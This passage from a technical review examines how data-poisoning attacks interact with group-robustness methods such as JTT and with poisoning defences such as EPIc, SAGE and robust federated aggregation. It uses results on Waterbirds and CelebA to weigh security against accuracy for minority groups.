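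Attackers don't need to know about the groups. When the poisoned samples came from a whole class, the attack succeeded 90.7% of the time for the non-blond class and 97.3% for the blond class. These two figures may be swapped, because poison from either non-blond group alone had succeeded more than 97% of the time, and poison from blond women alone had succeeded 91.2% of the time.

### How much poison JTT can tolerate

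The comparison with ERM covers only the subpopulation attack. The table gives the results on CelebA at seven levels of poisoning.

| Share poisoned | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, JTT | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 14.1% | 46.8% |
| Attack success, ERM | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy, JTT | 81.7% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 77.9% | 48.2% |
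| Worst-group accuracy, ERM | 43.3% | 43.3% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 41.1% | 45.0% | 45.6% |

The attack hardly affected ERM at any poisoning level. JTT was more vulnerable from 0.1% upwards, but its worst-group accuracy didn't fall at levels up to 0.5%, and at 1% it was still 33 points higher than ERM's. At 2%, almost all of that lead was gone. JTT is still the better choice for a developer who cares about worst-group accuracy and expects very little poison of this kind.

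A simple count helps explain where the damage starts. Suppose an attacker mislabels some members of a group that makes up a share $s$ of the training set. If JTT selects all the mislabelled examples and almost none of the group's correctly labelled ones, wrong labels outnumber right ones in the final training data once the poisoned share exceeds

$$\frac{s}{\lambda + 1}.$$

Non-blond men make up 41% of CelebA, and JTT's upweight factor on that dataset is 50. If they were the target, the threshold would be 0.8% of the training set, compared with about 20% for ERM. Attack success rises steeply between 0.5% and 2%, which fits this estimate. Gupta and colleagues use the same majority argument in their theory, where a simplified learner assigns the most common label in a subpopulation to all its members. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly, and at 2% JTT still classified many members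 of the target group correctly.

AFR, the last-layer method, also helped the subpopulation attack, but less. With 1% poison, attack success was 14.4% for AFR and 5.3% for ERM. With 0.5%, it was 2.1% and 1.0%. (A table caption gives the dataset as CelebA and the text gives it as MultiNLI. The text is probably right, because ERM's worst-group accuracy was 68% to 70%, which is typical of MultiNLI.)

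### The weak evidence on gradient matching

For gradient matching, the main test used only five target images. JTT misclassified one of the five in every run, a success rate of 20.0%. When the poison got no extra weight, the average was 13.3%, which corresponds to one misclassified target in two of the runs and none in the third. The two results therefore differ by one image in one run.

Five targets are too few to test an attack whose success depends heavily on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026) that gradient matching succeeded 78.9% of the time across 900 attacks on pictures of planes, each repeated eight times. But 59% of the attacks always succeeded, and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. If 17% of targets are this hard, five random targets would include no hard ones 38% of the time and at least two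 21% of the time.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues repeated the test with 100 targets. The attack's success rate was 8.6% with standard JTT and 5.6% when the poison got no extra weight, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for each. This difference is more reliable, but the attack may not have caused it. Success meant misclassifying a target landbird, which a model can do without any attack. Average accuracy was also 2.3 points lower when JTT upweighted the poison, so a general loss of accuracy could account for most of the three-point difference. A control model trained without poison would show how many targets JTT misclassifies anyway.

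The case without upweighting is also a poor benchmark for this attack. If 47 of the 56 waterbirds on land were poison, removing them from the error set also removed most of the minority images JTT is supposed to upweight. Worst-group accuracy was still almost the same in both cases, at 76.1% and 75.9%.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also argue that, under certain assumptions, methods that select examples by their loss can't separate poisoned examples from minority groups. They call this an impossibility result.

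The lemma is about two labels and a spurious attribute with two values. Let $p_{y,a}$ be the average probability that the identification model gives to the correct label in the group with label $y$ and attribute $a$. The attacker makes poison by flipping the labels of images from one group, so the model gives the poison's recorded label an average probability of $1 - p_{y,a}$. Let $p_{\max}$ be the highest of the four group averages, and assume that only one group has it. Assume also that

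$$p_{\max} > 1 - p_{y,a} \quad \text{for every group.}$$

The lemma states that poison made from the best-learned group has a lower average probability than every legitimate group, or

$$1 - p_{\max} < p_{y,a}.$$

This is the assumption with its terms rearranged, so the lemma's conclusion holds only when the assumption does. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that a realistic attacker can plant only a few samples, but that doesn't guarantee it. The assumption requires the highest and lowest group averages to add up to more than 1. A model that looks only at the background and is always 95% confident gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for landbirds on land and 0.05 for waterbirds on land. These add up to exactly 1, so the assumption fails however little poison there is. It holds if the model has learned enough about the birds to be less wrong about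 waterbirds on land.

It apparently does hold on CelebA. A group with an average loss of $\ell$ must have an average probability of at least $e^{-\ell}$, so the losses in the table above imply an average probability of at least 0.93 for non-blond men and at least 0.15 for every group. These two bounds add up to 1.08.

The theorem goes from averages to single examples. Let $\mu_c$ be a legitimate group's average probability and $\mu_p$ the poison's. Assume that the probabilities have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both and that the two examples compared are independent. If

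$$\sigma \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon}} - 1}\cdot\frac{\mu_c - \mu_p}{2},$$

then a random poison sample has a higher loss than a random member of the group with a probability of more than $1-\epsilon$.

Suppose the model gives the correct label an average probability of 0.95 for landbirds on land and 0.35 for waterbirds on land, the lowest of the four groups. Poison made from landbirds on land has an average of 0.05, which is 0.30 below waterbirds on land. For the theorem to guarantee this ordering 90% of the time, $\epsilon$ must be 0.1 and $\sigma$ at most 0.035. The next table shows how fast the guarantee weakens as the probabilities spread out. Its last column gives the approximate chance of this ordering if the probabilities follow a bell curve.

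| Standard deviation | Guaranteed by the theorem | With bell-shaped spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 90% | Over 99% |
| 0.057 | 77% | Over 99% |
| 0.10 | 48% | 98% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 92% |

The condition is too strict for a typical JTT run. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the identification model classified one in eight waterbirds on land correctly, so it gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.5 for those birds. If the group's average is 0.35, its standard deviation must be at least 0.057. Assuming equal standard deviations is also unrealistic. This poison has the same spread as landbirds on land, the best-learned group, which it came from, so the model would have to be as consistent on waterbirds on land as on landbirds on land.

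But these objections affect the guarantee more than the conclusion. The theorem covers even the worst possible distributions. With more ordinary ones, the poisoned samples would usually have the higher loss even at a standard deviation of 0.15.

The theorem also assumes that poison differs from clean samples only in its flipped labels, as in the subpopulation attack. It doesn't apply to backdoor attacks, whose marker makes poisoned images look different from clean ones, or to gradient matching, which leaves the labels correct.

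### Could a second cut-off remove the poison?

If poisoned samples have a higher loss than every legitimate group, any rule that selects all examples above a single loss cut-off must select the poison whenever it selects the minority. JTT uses such a rule. With two labels, it selects every example whose label gets a probability below 0.5. But because the poison has the higher loss, a second, upper cut-off could exclude it and keep the minority examples between the two.

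The theorem's proof provides this cut-off, which is the midpoint between the two averages, 0.20 in the example. When the condition holds for $\epsilon = 0.1$, the proof shows that at least 95% of the poison has a probability below 0.20 and at least 95% of the legitimate group, the waterbirds on land, has a higher one. Discarding every example with a loss above 1.6 (a probability below 0.20) would therefore remove almost all the poison and keep almost all the waterbirds on land. So two cut-offs would work under the same conditions in which the theorem shows that one fails.

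In practice, a developer doesn't know where to set the upper cut-off. DORO, a method from Zhai and colleagues, discards the samples with the highest losses and upweights those with the next highest. It requires a guess of how much of the data is contaminated, and the guess must be at least as high as the true share. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1% of Waterbirds and the developer guesses 2%. If the poison samples had the highest losses and the waterbirds on land had the next highest, discarding the top 96 images would remove all 47 poison samples and 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on naturally occurring outliers, not on planted samples, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not try a second cut-off.

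The ordering can also reverse when there is more poison. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, studied attacks, most of which poisoned 10% of the training set. Networks learned these backdoors more easily than the real task, so most low-loss examples were poison. An upper cut-off would miss them. JTT would probably not select them either, but an attacker with that much poison doesn't need the extra weight. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested nothing above 2%, so it is unclear at what poisoning rate the poison stops being hard to learn in JTT's first stage.

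*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) proves that worst-case training can tolerate poisoned samples for some linear models. The attacker can inspect the training data and replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of it with anything. The algorithm estimates certain averages of the inputs with methods that a small number of extreme points can't distort much, rather than sorting examples by loss. Its error in the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so four times as much poisoned data at most doubles the bound.

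This guarantee doesn't carry over to JTT. It requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and it protects against small shifts in the data, not changes in the proportions of hidden groups. Li and colleagues avoid objectives like CVaR, which DORO builds on, because these are sensitive to outliers.

### Do other selection signals share the weakness?

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested JTT, GEORGE and AFR. They argue that four more methods share the weakness, but did not test them. One is CnC, which they expect to give misclassified poisoned samples similar representations to correctly classified examples with the same label. This would make the attack more effective.

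The other three rely on disagreement. One compares several passes through a network with different parts switched off at random, another compares the networks in a committee, and SELF can compare a network stopped early with a fully trained one. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues reason that disagreement indicates uncertainty, that models are uncertain about examples that are hard to learn, and that small attacks produce such examples. They also note that different measures of difficulty tend to be strongly correlated.

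This argument has a gap, because disagreement doesn't depend on the recorded label. A picture of a landbird on land that is mislabeled "waterbird" and has no marker is easy to classify. Networks that haven't memorized its label should all confidently predict "landbird", so the example has a high loss but causes little disagreement. Selecting by entropy is robust to random label errors for the same reason.

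The argument is more convincing if one of the networks has learned from the poisoned samples. An early network may then predict "landbird" and a later one "waterbird". SELF compares its networks on held-out examples, whose labels they can't have memorized, so it may be safe from simple label flipping. A backdoor is more dangerous, because a network that has learned the marker will respond to it in held-out images too. Running SELF against both attacks would test this.

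An attacker who knows the selection rule can also design poison to satisfy it. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in active learning, where a model chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next, often those it is least sure about. Zhi and colleagues made poison that was correctly labelled but that the model was unsure about. Poisoning 0.5% to 1% of the pool produced attack success rates of up to 94%. They assumed that the attacker had full access to the model, and they did not test group robustness methods. Still, their results suggest that selecting by uncertainty instead of loss, as END does, may protect against accidents better than against an informed attacker.

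### Related work since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the JTT and GEORGE experiments. Later papers mostly deal with related problems. For example, *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses hidden groups and outliers together in models that predict the time until an event.

The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) observes that only a few studies have treated backdoors as a kind of spurious correlation. The two are similar because a backdoor marker goes with a label in the training data without determining the true class. The survey suggests defending against backdoors by adapting methods for spurious correlations, particularly those that look for features whose relationship to the label stays the same across environments. The results for JTT show that not every method for spurious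 correlations will work as a defense. JTT upweights the exceptions to the correlation between background and label, which weakens that correlation. When the exceptions carry a marker, upweighting them also strengthens the correlation between the marker and the attacker's label.

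## Do defences against poisoning harm small groups?

JTT gives extra weight to examples that are hard to learn, which helps an attacker whose poison samples are also hard to learn. Many defences do the opposite and remove hard or unusual examples from the training set. If minority examples are as hard or unusual for the model as poison samples, such a defence will probably remove both.

### How EPIc chooses what to remove

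Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) introduced one such defence, EPIc (effective poison identification), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. They designed it mainly for attacks on a chosen target image, such as gradient matching. An example's *gradient* is the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. To work, a poison sample must have nearly the same gradient as the target image would have if it carried the attacker's label.

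Few poison samples manage this. When Yang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, only about 8% of the poison samples were responsible for the attack's success. During training, the gradients of these samples moved away from the rest of their class, each along a different path, and became isolated. EPIc looks for this isolation:

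1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period, 10 to 30 epochs in the original tests.
2. Within each class, choose *medoids*, examples picked so that every gradient in the class is as close as possible to that of some medoid. In total, 10% to 30% of the data become medoids.
3. Assign every other example to its nearest medoid, and drop any medoid that has no examples assigned to it.
4. Train on the remaining data for a few epochs, then return to step 2.

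On CIFAR-10, EPIc cut the success rate of the gradient matching attack from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. CIFAR-10 has equally large classes and no recorded minority groups, so these tests could not measure harm to such groups.

### Why minority examples look isolated

To save time, EPIc uses only the gradient with respect to the input of the network's last layer. On a task with two labels, such as Waterbirds, this makes the method much simpler than it appears. For an example with recorded label $y$, the gradient is

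$$\nabla_h \ell_i = -(1-p_i)\,(w_y - w_{y'}),$$

where $h$ is the input to the last layer, $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, and $w_y$ and $w_{y'}$ are the layer's weights for the two labels. All examples with the same label therefore have gradients along a single line, and the distance between two of them is proportional to $|p_i - p_j|$. EPIc then compares examples only by how well the model predicts their labels.

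Suppose five images labelled "waterbird" have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.60 and 0.30, and EPIc chooses three medoids. The best choice is 0.98, 0.60 and 0.30. The two remaining images are both closest to the medoid at 0.98, so the medoids at 0.60 and 0.30 have no other images assigned to them, and EPIc drops them. The image at 0.60 could be a real waterbird on land and the one at 0.30 a mislabelled landbird.

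Yang and colleagues stress that effective poison samples are not simply those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, dropping high-loss examples removed more clean data than EPIc did and missed most of the effective poison. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so two examples with the same loss can have different gradients, depending on which wrong classes the model favours. With two classes this difference disappears. Even then, EPIc isn't quite a loss cut-off, because it would keep a dense cluster of high-loss examples.

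The published algorithm also chooses the same number of medoids for each class. If it chose a tenth of the Waterbirds images as medoids, there would be one for about every 5 images labelled "waterbird" and one for about every 15 labelled "landbird". Isolated medoids should therefore be more common among waterbirds, the class that contains the smallest group.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tracked which examples EPIc removed from poisoned versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. EPIc removed the smallest group at about the same rate as the poison, and in some cases it eventually removed nearly all of both. It removed far fewer majority examples. In Waterbirds, the removal of landbirds on water fell in between.

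### How much accuracy the worst group loses

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured the effect of these removals by comparing ordinary EPIc with a version that never dropped a minority example. The CelebA tests used a random tenth of the dataset. Average accuracy is over the whole test set.

| Dataset and attack | Worst group, minority spared | Worst group, ordinary EPIc | Average, minority spared | Average, ordinary EPIc |
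|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

On CelebA, dropping minority examples lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.3 points, while average accuracy rose by 0.1. Blond men are about 0.9% of the data, so a 14-point loss on them lowers the average by only about 0.13 points, which a small gain on the other groups can offset. The losses on Waterbirds are less certain. The 3.2-point loss under the backdoor attack is smaller than ordinary EPIc's standard deviation of 6.0 points over three runs.

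The CelebA loss also shrinks as the dataset grows, from 9.2 points with a fifth of the images to 3.9 with half and 2.3 with all of them. On the full dataset, the standard deviations were 5.8 and 3.0 points. The loss shrank mainly because worst-group accuracy fell from 54.8% to 45.9% in the version that spared the minority. The evidence for serious harm on CelebA therefore comes mainly from the smaller samples.

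The removals did not measurably improve security. Both versions of EPIc held the success rates of the backdoor and subpopulation attacks to about zero, and gradient matching succeeded 13.3% of the time with either. These attacks had also mostly failed in the earlier JTT tests when the poison got no extra weight, so EPIc probably had little to prevent. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not report a matching run without EPIc, so the total harm from using the defence is unknown. A version that drops only majority examples also rebalances the groups, so it may do better than ERM.

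### Other filters that remove some groups more than others

Other defences have the same problem as EPIc. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (2023) evaluated several defences and found that many improved robustness to poisoning but reduced fairness between subpopulations. It recommended including a fairness measure in the standard evaluation of defences.

A filter can also do damage when the data contain no poison. *TraceGuard* (2026), a defence for models trained on images and text, reports a test on clean data with equal numbers of examples from three sources. The filter removed 20% of the mixture, including 41.4% of the examples from CC3M, a set of captioned web images, but only 5.7% of those from the validation set of COCO, another captioned image set. Since the sources were the same size, rarity can't explain the disparity. The filter also had no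 reliable way to detect that the data were clean and leave them unfiltered.

The cause may be more general than any one filter. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a filter meant to protect the privacy of training examples. On coloured digits, the filter removed minority examples more often and reduced accuracy on their groups, though the effect was weaker when colour was less closely tied to the label. The paper also measured how much a single test example revealed about its presence in the training data without the filter. It used a measure, $\varepsilon$, under which one example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. The estimated lower bound on $\varepsilon$ was 1.145 for a minority example and 0.043 for a majority one, which correspond to factors of 3.1 and 1.04. A network has few similar examples from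 which to learn a minority image, so each one has more influence, and any filter that removes individually influential examples will tend to remove minorities.

### Robust aggregation in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train copies of a model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. The server normally averages the updates, which lets a single malicious client shift the result by any amount. Robust aggregation limits the influence of extreme updates.

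This can also remove the influence of an honest client with unusual data. Suppose one of ten clients has the minority images, and its update would raise a parameter by 10, while the other nine would each lower it by 1. The mean update is +0.1, but the median is −1, and so is a trimmed mean that discards the two highest and two lowest values.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared three robust rules with plain averaging, using 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. SparseFed, the third rule, changes fewer than 5% of the parameters at each step. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points, with standard deviations.

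| Rule | Clients with minority examples | Loss in worst-group accuracy | Loss in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | All | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | All | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed, no momentum | All | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed, with momentum | All | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed, with momentum | 10% | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

The median gives the clearest evidence, because worst-group accuracy fell by 24 points while average accuracy did not fall. SparseFed's results are harder to interpret. Each setting had only three runs, and the spreads are so large that at least one run in each setting must have lost more than 20 points of average accuracy. Training may have gone wrong in those runs. The difference between spreading the minority examples over all clients and giving them to a tenth of the clients is also well within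 the variation. The comparison doesn't report attack success, so it doesn't show how much security the defences provided in exchange for these losses.

A more recent paper, *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), studies similar questions with real participants, in groups of a few hospitals. Krum, a rule that selects an update close to its neighbours, needs at least $2f+3$ clients to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, so with four hospitals it can't tolerate even one. Weighting hospitals by their number of patients improves accuracy on clean data but makes robustness depend on each hospital's share of the data. For example, if one hospital has more than half the data, a weighted median equals that hospital's update, whatever the others send.

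*FUSE* (2026) describes a federated method that gives more weight to clients with high losses, much as JTT does with examples. The method screens updates using 20 trusted examples per class, and a separate audit in the evaluation checks whether honest clients with high losses pass the screening.

### Combining EPIc with Just Train Twice

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried combining the two methods on Waterbirds with the backdoor attack. They first ran EPIc to find the poison, then removed every example it had flagged from JTT's error set and upweighted the rest. EPIc flagged more examples the longer it ran.

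| Filter | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 20.4% | 86.7% |
| EPIc, 3 epochs | 76.5% | 14.8% | 91.9% |
| EPIc, 5 epochs | 73.4% | 6.7% | 82.8% |
| EPIc, 7 epochs | 42.3% | 0.9% | 93.4% |
| Perfect filter | 81.4% | 0.5% | 91.0% |

Reducing attack success to below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by 35.7 points. A filter that flagged all the poison and nothing else would have kept worst-group accuracy above 80%, so the two goals don't conflict in principle. The intermediate setting, stopping after five epochs, reduced attack success by two thirds and worst-group accuracy by only 4.6 points, although that accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.4 points. In practice, a developer can't measure the success of an unknown attack and so wouldn't know when to stop.

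The accuracy of 42.3% is lower than ERM usually achieves on Waterbirds, perhaps because of which images remained in the error set. If EPIc removed all 49 waterbirds on land from the error set in Liu and colleagues' original experiment and nothing else, JTT would still upweight the other images 100 times, and waterbirds on land would fall from 1.2% of the training data to 0.2%. An imperfect filter can thus make JTT harm the group it is supposed to help. The setting with the lowest worst-group accuracy also had the highest average accuracy.

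Defences that check inputs while the model is in use face the same conflict. STRIP alters each input in several ways and flags it if the predictions stay unusually confident, as they tend to when a backdoor marker controls them. On a JTT model, no threshold caught the marked images without also flagging clean ones. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suspect that the cause is JTT's strong $\ell_2$ penalty, which makes the model less confident in all its predictions.

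### Comparing the data with a trusted set

Some defences compare training examples with a small set of trusted ones, usually between 10 and 1,000, instead of looking for outliers. These sets normally have the same mix of groups as the training data. A random sample of 100 Waterbirds images would have a 31% chance of containing no waterbirds on land, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about 12 of them. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect such defences to remove minority examples too, but think a trusted set with balanced groups might prevent this. They tested neither prediction.

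The group-labelled validation set that JTT uses for tuning could serve as a trusted set if it is free of poison. Building a trusted set from the training data is riskier, because the poison may be concentrated in the group the developer needs. In the backdoor test on Waterbirds, nearly half of the images recorded as waterbirds on land were poison. A person could spot those wrong labels, but correctly labelled poison is much harder to find. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of such samples. In the same study, five defences that rely on trusted sets failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned.

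SAGE, a defence from October 2026, also makes use of the poison that an inspection finds. Its default verified set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, two clean ones from each class and two known poison samples. A network trained on a different dataset turns each image into a feature vector, and SAGE computes

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between training image $i$ and verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is 0.5 or more.

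SAGE is far more selective than EPIc. In one gradient-matching test on CIFAR-10, both defences held attack success to 5%, but SAGE removed about 900 images and EPIc removed about 20,000, or 40% of the training set. EPIc removed only about 60 of the 500 poison samples, fewer than if it had removed the same number of images at random. Removing those few may be enough if, as Yang and colleagues found, only a few poison samples matter, but EPIc can still discard a lot of clean data.

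Han and colleagues did not test SAGE on minority groups. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, measured overall accuracy, and recorded no spurious attributes. The closest evidence is that SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean images covered every class equally, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were a random sample. A random sample of 20 images from ten equally sized classes misses one class on average, which leaves clean images from that class without a close match among the verified images.

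The same could happen to a missing group. If $\tau = 13$ and a clean waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poison samples and 0.7 to all 20 clean images, its score is 0.57 and SAGE removes it. Replacing just one of the 20 clean images with another waterbird on land, whose similarity to the first is 0.95, lowers the score to 0.38, so SAGE keeps the first waterbird.

SAGE is also limited against the attacks on JTT because its score depends on what an image looks like and ignores the recorded label. A landbird that an attacker has relabelled "waterbird" still looks like any other landbird, so SAGE can't separate it from clean landbirds unless the image also carries a visible marker. Han and colleagues tested only attacks that keep the correct labels.

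### Limiting how far corruption spreads

A defence can also leave the data alone and correct the model's predictions. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, require that corrupting one group's data should have little effect on other groups. For a dataset $S$, a corrupted version $S'$ and the resulting predictors $p$ and $p'$, they require for every specified group $C$ that

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x)-p'(x))\,\mathbf{1}(x\in C)\big]\right| \le \text{dist}_C(S,S') + \varepsilon.$$

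The left side is the change in the average prediction on the group, multiplied by the group's share of the population. The distance on the right measures only changes to data inside the group, so if nobody changes those data, the average prediction can barely change.

The definition is closely tied to *multiaccuracy*, which requires the average prediction in each group to match the average label. Hu and colleagues prove that any useful algorithm with their property must be multiaccurate. Their method starts from an ordinary model and looks for a group whose average prediction differs from its average label by more than $\varepsilon$ (again scaled by the group's share). It shifts all predictions in that group by $\varepsilon$ toward the average label, then repeats until no such group remains. Every shift lowers the squared error on the training data, so the process must end.

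In one experiment with census data, researchers changed labels only for white men. Uncorrected models became biased for white women and for Black men and women, while corrected models kept low error for these groups with similar accuracy. Cleaning the labels by comparing neighbouring data points worked at low noise levels but did worse than the uncorrected models at high ones.

This guarantee doesn't solve JTT's problem, because the developer has to specify the groups in advance and the model has to recognize them from the input alone, since the corrections apply at test time. In Waterbirds, the groups could be land and water backgrounds but not "waterbirds on land", because the model has to predict the kind of bird. A model that gave every land image a 1.6% chance of showing a waterbird would be perfectly multiaccurate for backgrounds but would still misclassify every waterbird on land.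 The guarantee also weakens when the corruption is inside the group itself, such as when an attacker relabels landbirds on land.

### When the aim is a smaller dataset

Developers also discard training examples to save computation. The subset they keep is called a *coreset*, and many methods choose it by how hard the examples are. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues tested such methods on ten unpoisoned datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025). The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data, with difficulty measured as the distance between a trained network's predicted probabilities and the recorded label.

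| Examples kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% | 77.4% |
| Random, groups balanced | 83.3% | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| Hardest | 74.6% | 38.3% | 63.0% |
| Easiest | 30.2% | 79.0% | 43.2% |

Keeping the easiest examples is the closest to outlier filtering. It nearly halved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but raised it by 20 points on CelebA. Class sizes may explain the difference, because Dharmasiri and colleagues also balanced the classes as far as the data allowed. If they aimed for equal numbers, the Waterbirds coreset would have kept 959 of the 1,113 waterbirds, and the 154 left out could easily include all 56 on land. The CelebA coreset had room for more blond people than the dataset contains, so it would have kept every blond man, however hard to classify. If this explanation is right, a filter would do little harm to a small group if it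 removed nothing from that group's class.

Keeping the hardest examples also worked badly when the coreset was very small, because they include mislabelled and very unusual images. With coresets of 2% and 5% of Waterbirds, leaving out the hardest 3% of examples and keeping the next hardest improved worst-group accuracy. This resembles the upper loss cut-off that might protect JTT from poison, though the examples discarded here were natural rather than poisoned. Balancing the groups did not remove the problem. Small coresets with the hardest images from each group did no better than those with random images from the same groups, and often did worse.

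Scores based on distances between image features, with no training on the task, were much less informative about group membership. On three of the more realistic datasets, they identified minority examples little better than chance. A defence that compares such features, as SAGE does, may therefore be less likely to single out minorities than one that relies on losses or gradients. Waterbirds was a partial exception, because its features carried some information about the groups.

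## How much average accuracy is given up?

Giving a neglected group more weight in training leaves less for the others and usually lowers average accuracy. The size of the drop depends on how the average weights the groups, which varies between papers. For Liu and colleagues' ERM network on Waterbirds, weighting the four groups' accuracies by their shares of the training set gives the published average of 97.3%, while weighting them equally gives 85.4%.

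A third option counts every test image once. In the Waterbirds test set, half the birds of each kind are on the wrong background. By the counts in Hill and colleagues, landbirds on each background make up about 39% of the test images and waterbirds on each background about 11%, so this average is 85.9%. Recent papers still use different averages. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* weights groups by their size in the training data, while *SegDebias* (2025), a method for models that combine images and text, takes the mean over all examples.

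This choice can turn a loss in average accuracy into a gain. JTT's published average on Waterbirds is 93.3%, four points below ERM's. But its worst-group accuracy is 86.7%, so its average with groups weighted equally must be at least 86.7%, which is higher than ERM's 85.4% on the same measure. The table shows a tighter minimum, calculated from JTT's published average and its worst-group accuracy.

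| Dataset | Weights | ERM | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Training shares | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Waterbirds | Test shares | 85.9% | About 90% or more |
| Waterbirds | Equal | 85.4% | About 89% or more |
| CelebA | Training shares | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | Equal | 82.7% | About 85% or more |

The relevant average depends on the mix of images the model will be used on. The published figures imply that JTT lowered accuracy on the two majority groups of Waterbirds from 98.6% to about 93% and raised it on the two minority groups from 73.1% to at least 86.7%. If the proportions within each pair stay as they were in training, ERM makes fewer errors overall when minority images are less than about 17% of the total, and JTT makes fewer when they are more than about 27%. Between those thresholds, which method makes fewer errors depends on group accuracies that Liu and colleagues did not publish.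 Minority images are 5% of the training set and 50% of the test set, so ERM does better at the training set's mix and JTT at the test set's.

Of the four standard datasets, only Waterbirds has a different mix of groups in its test set than in its training set. On the other three, average accuracy is nearly the same whether groups are weighted by their training shares or each test example is counted once.

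It is easy to mix the two kinds of average in one table by mistake. Gourabathina and colleagues list an average of 84.1% for an ERM network on Waterbirds and 93.3% for JTT, the latter copied from the original JTT paper. JTT therefore seems to gain nine points, although it lost four in the original comparison. The 84.1% is far too low to be an average weighted by the groups' training shares, given that the network's worst-group accuracy is 69.1%. An accuracy of 89.7% on landbirds on land would be enough to reach that average even if the other three groups all scored 69.1%, and ERM normally gets nearly all landbirds on land right.

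### The measured cost of each method

The next table shows how much each method in Liu and colleagues' comparison changed average accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points. The averages are as published, and the last two columns are means over the four datasets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean, average accuracy | Mean, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
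| CVaR DRO | −1.3 | −13.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −3.7 | +5.9 |
| Learning from Failure | −6.1 | −10.5 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −4.6 | +9.8 |
| JTT | −4.0 | −7.6 | −3.8 | −1.5 | −4.2 | +16.2 |
| Group DRO | −3.8 | −2.7 | −1.0 | −3.7 | −2.8 | +20.7 |

JTT's mean loss in average accuracy was 4.2 points, but the loss varied widely between datasets. On CivilComments, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points while worst-group accuracy rose by 11.9. On MultiNLI, average accuracy fell by 3.8 points and worst-group accuracy rose by only 4.7. CelebA had both the largest loss in average accuracy (7.6 points) and the largest gain in worst-group accuracy (33.9 points).

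On CelebA, the worst group under ERM is blond men, who make up only 0.85% of the data, so improving their accuracy hardly affects the average. JTT raises their accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1%, which adds about 0.3 points to the average. Losses in the other groups must then have lowered the average by about 7.9 points. For each additional blond man JTT classified correctly, it misclassified up to 27 additional people from the other groups. The same calculation gives up to 9 for group DRO.

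### Losses that a better method avoids

A model is *Pareto efficient* if no other model of the same type has a lower loss on one group without a higher loss on another. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of all such models. If a method produces a model off the frontier, some of the loss is unnecessary, because another model of the same type would do better on at least one group and no worse on the others.

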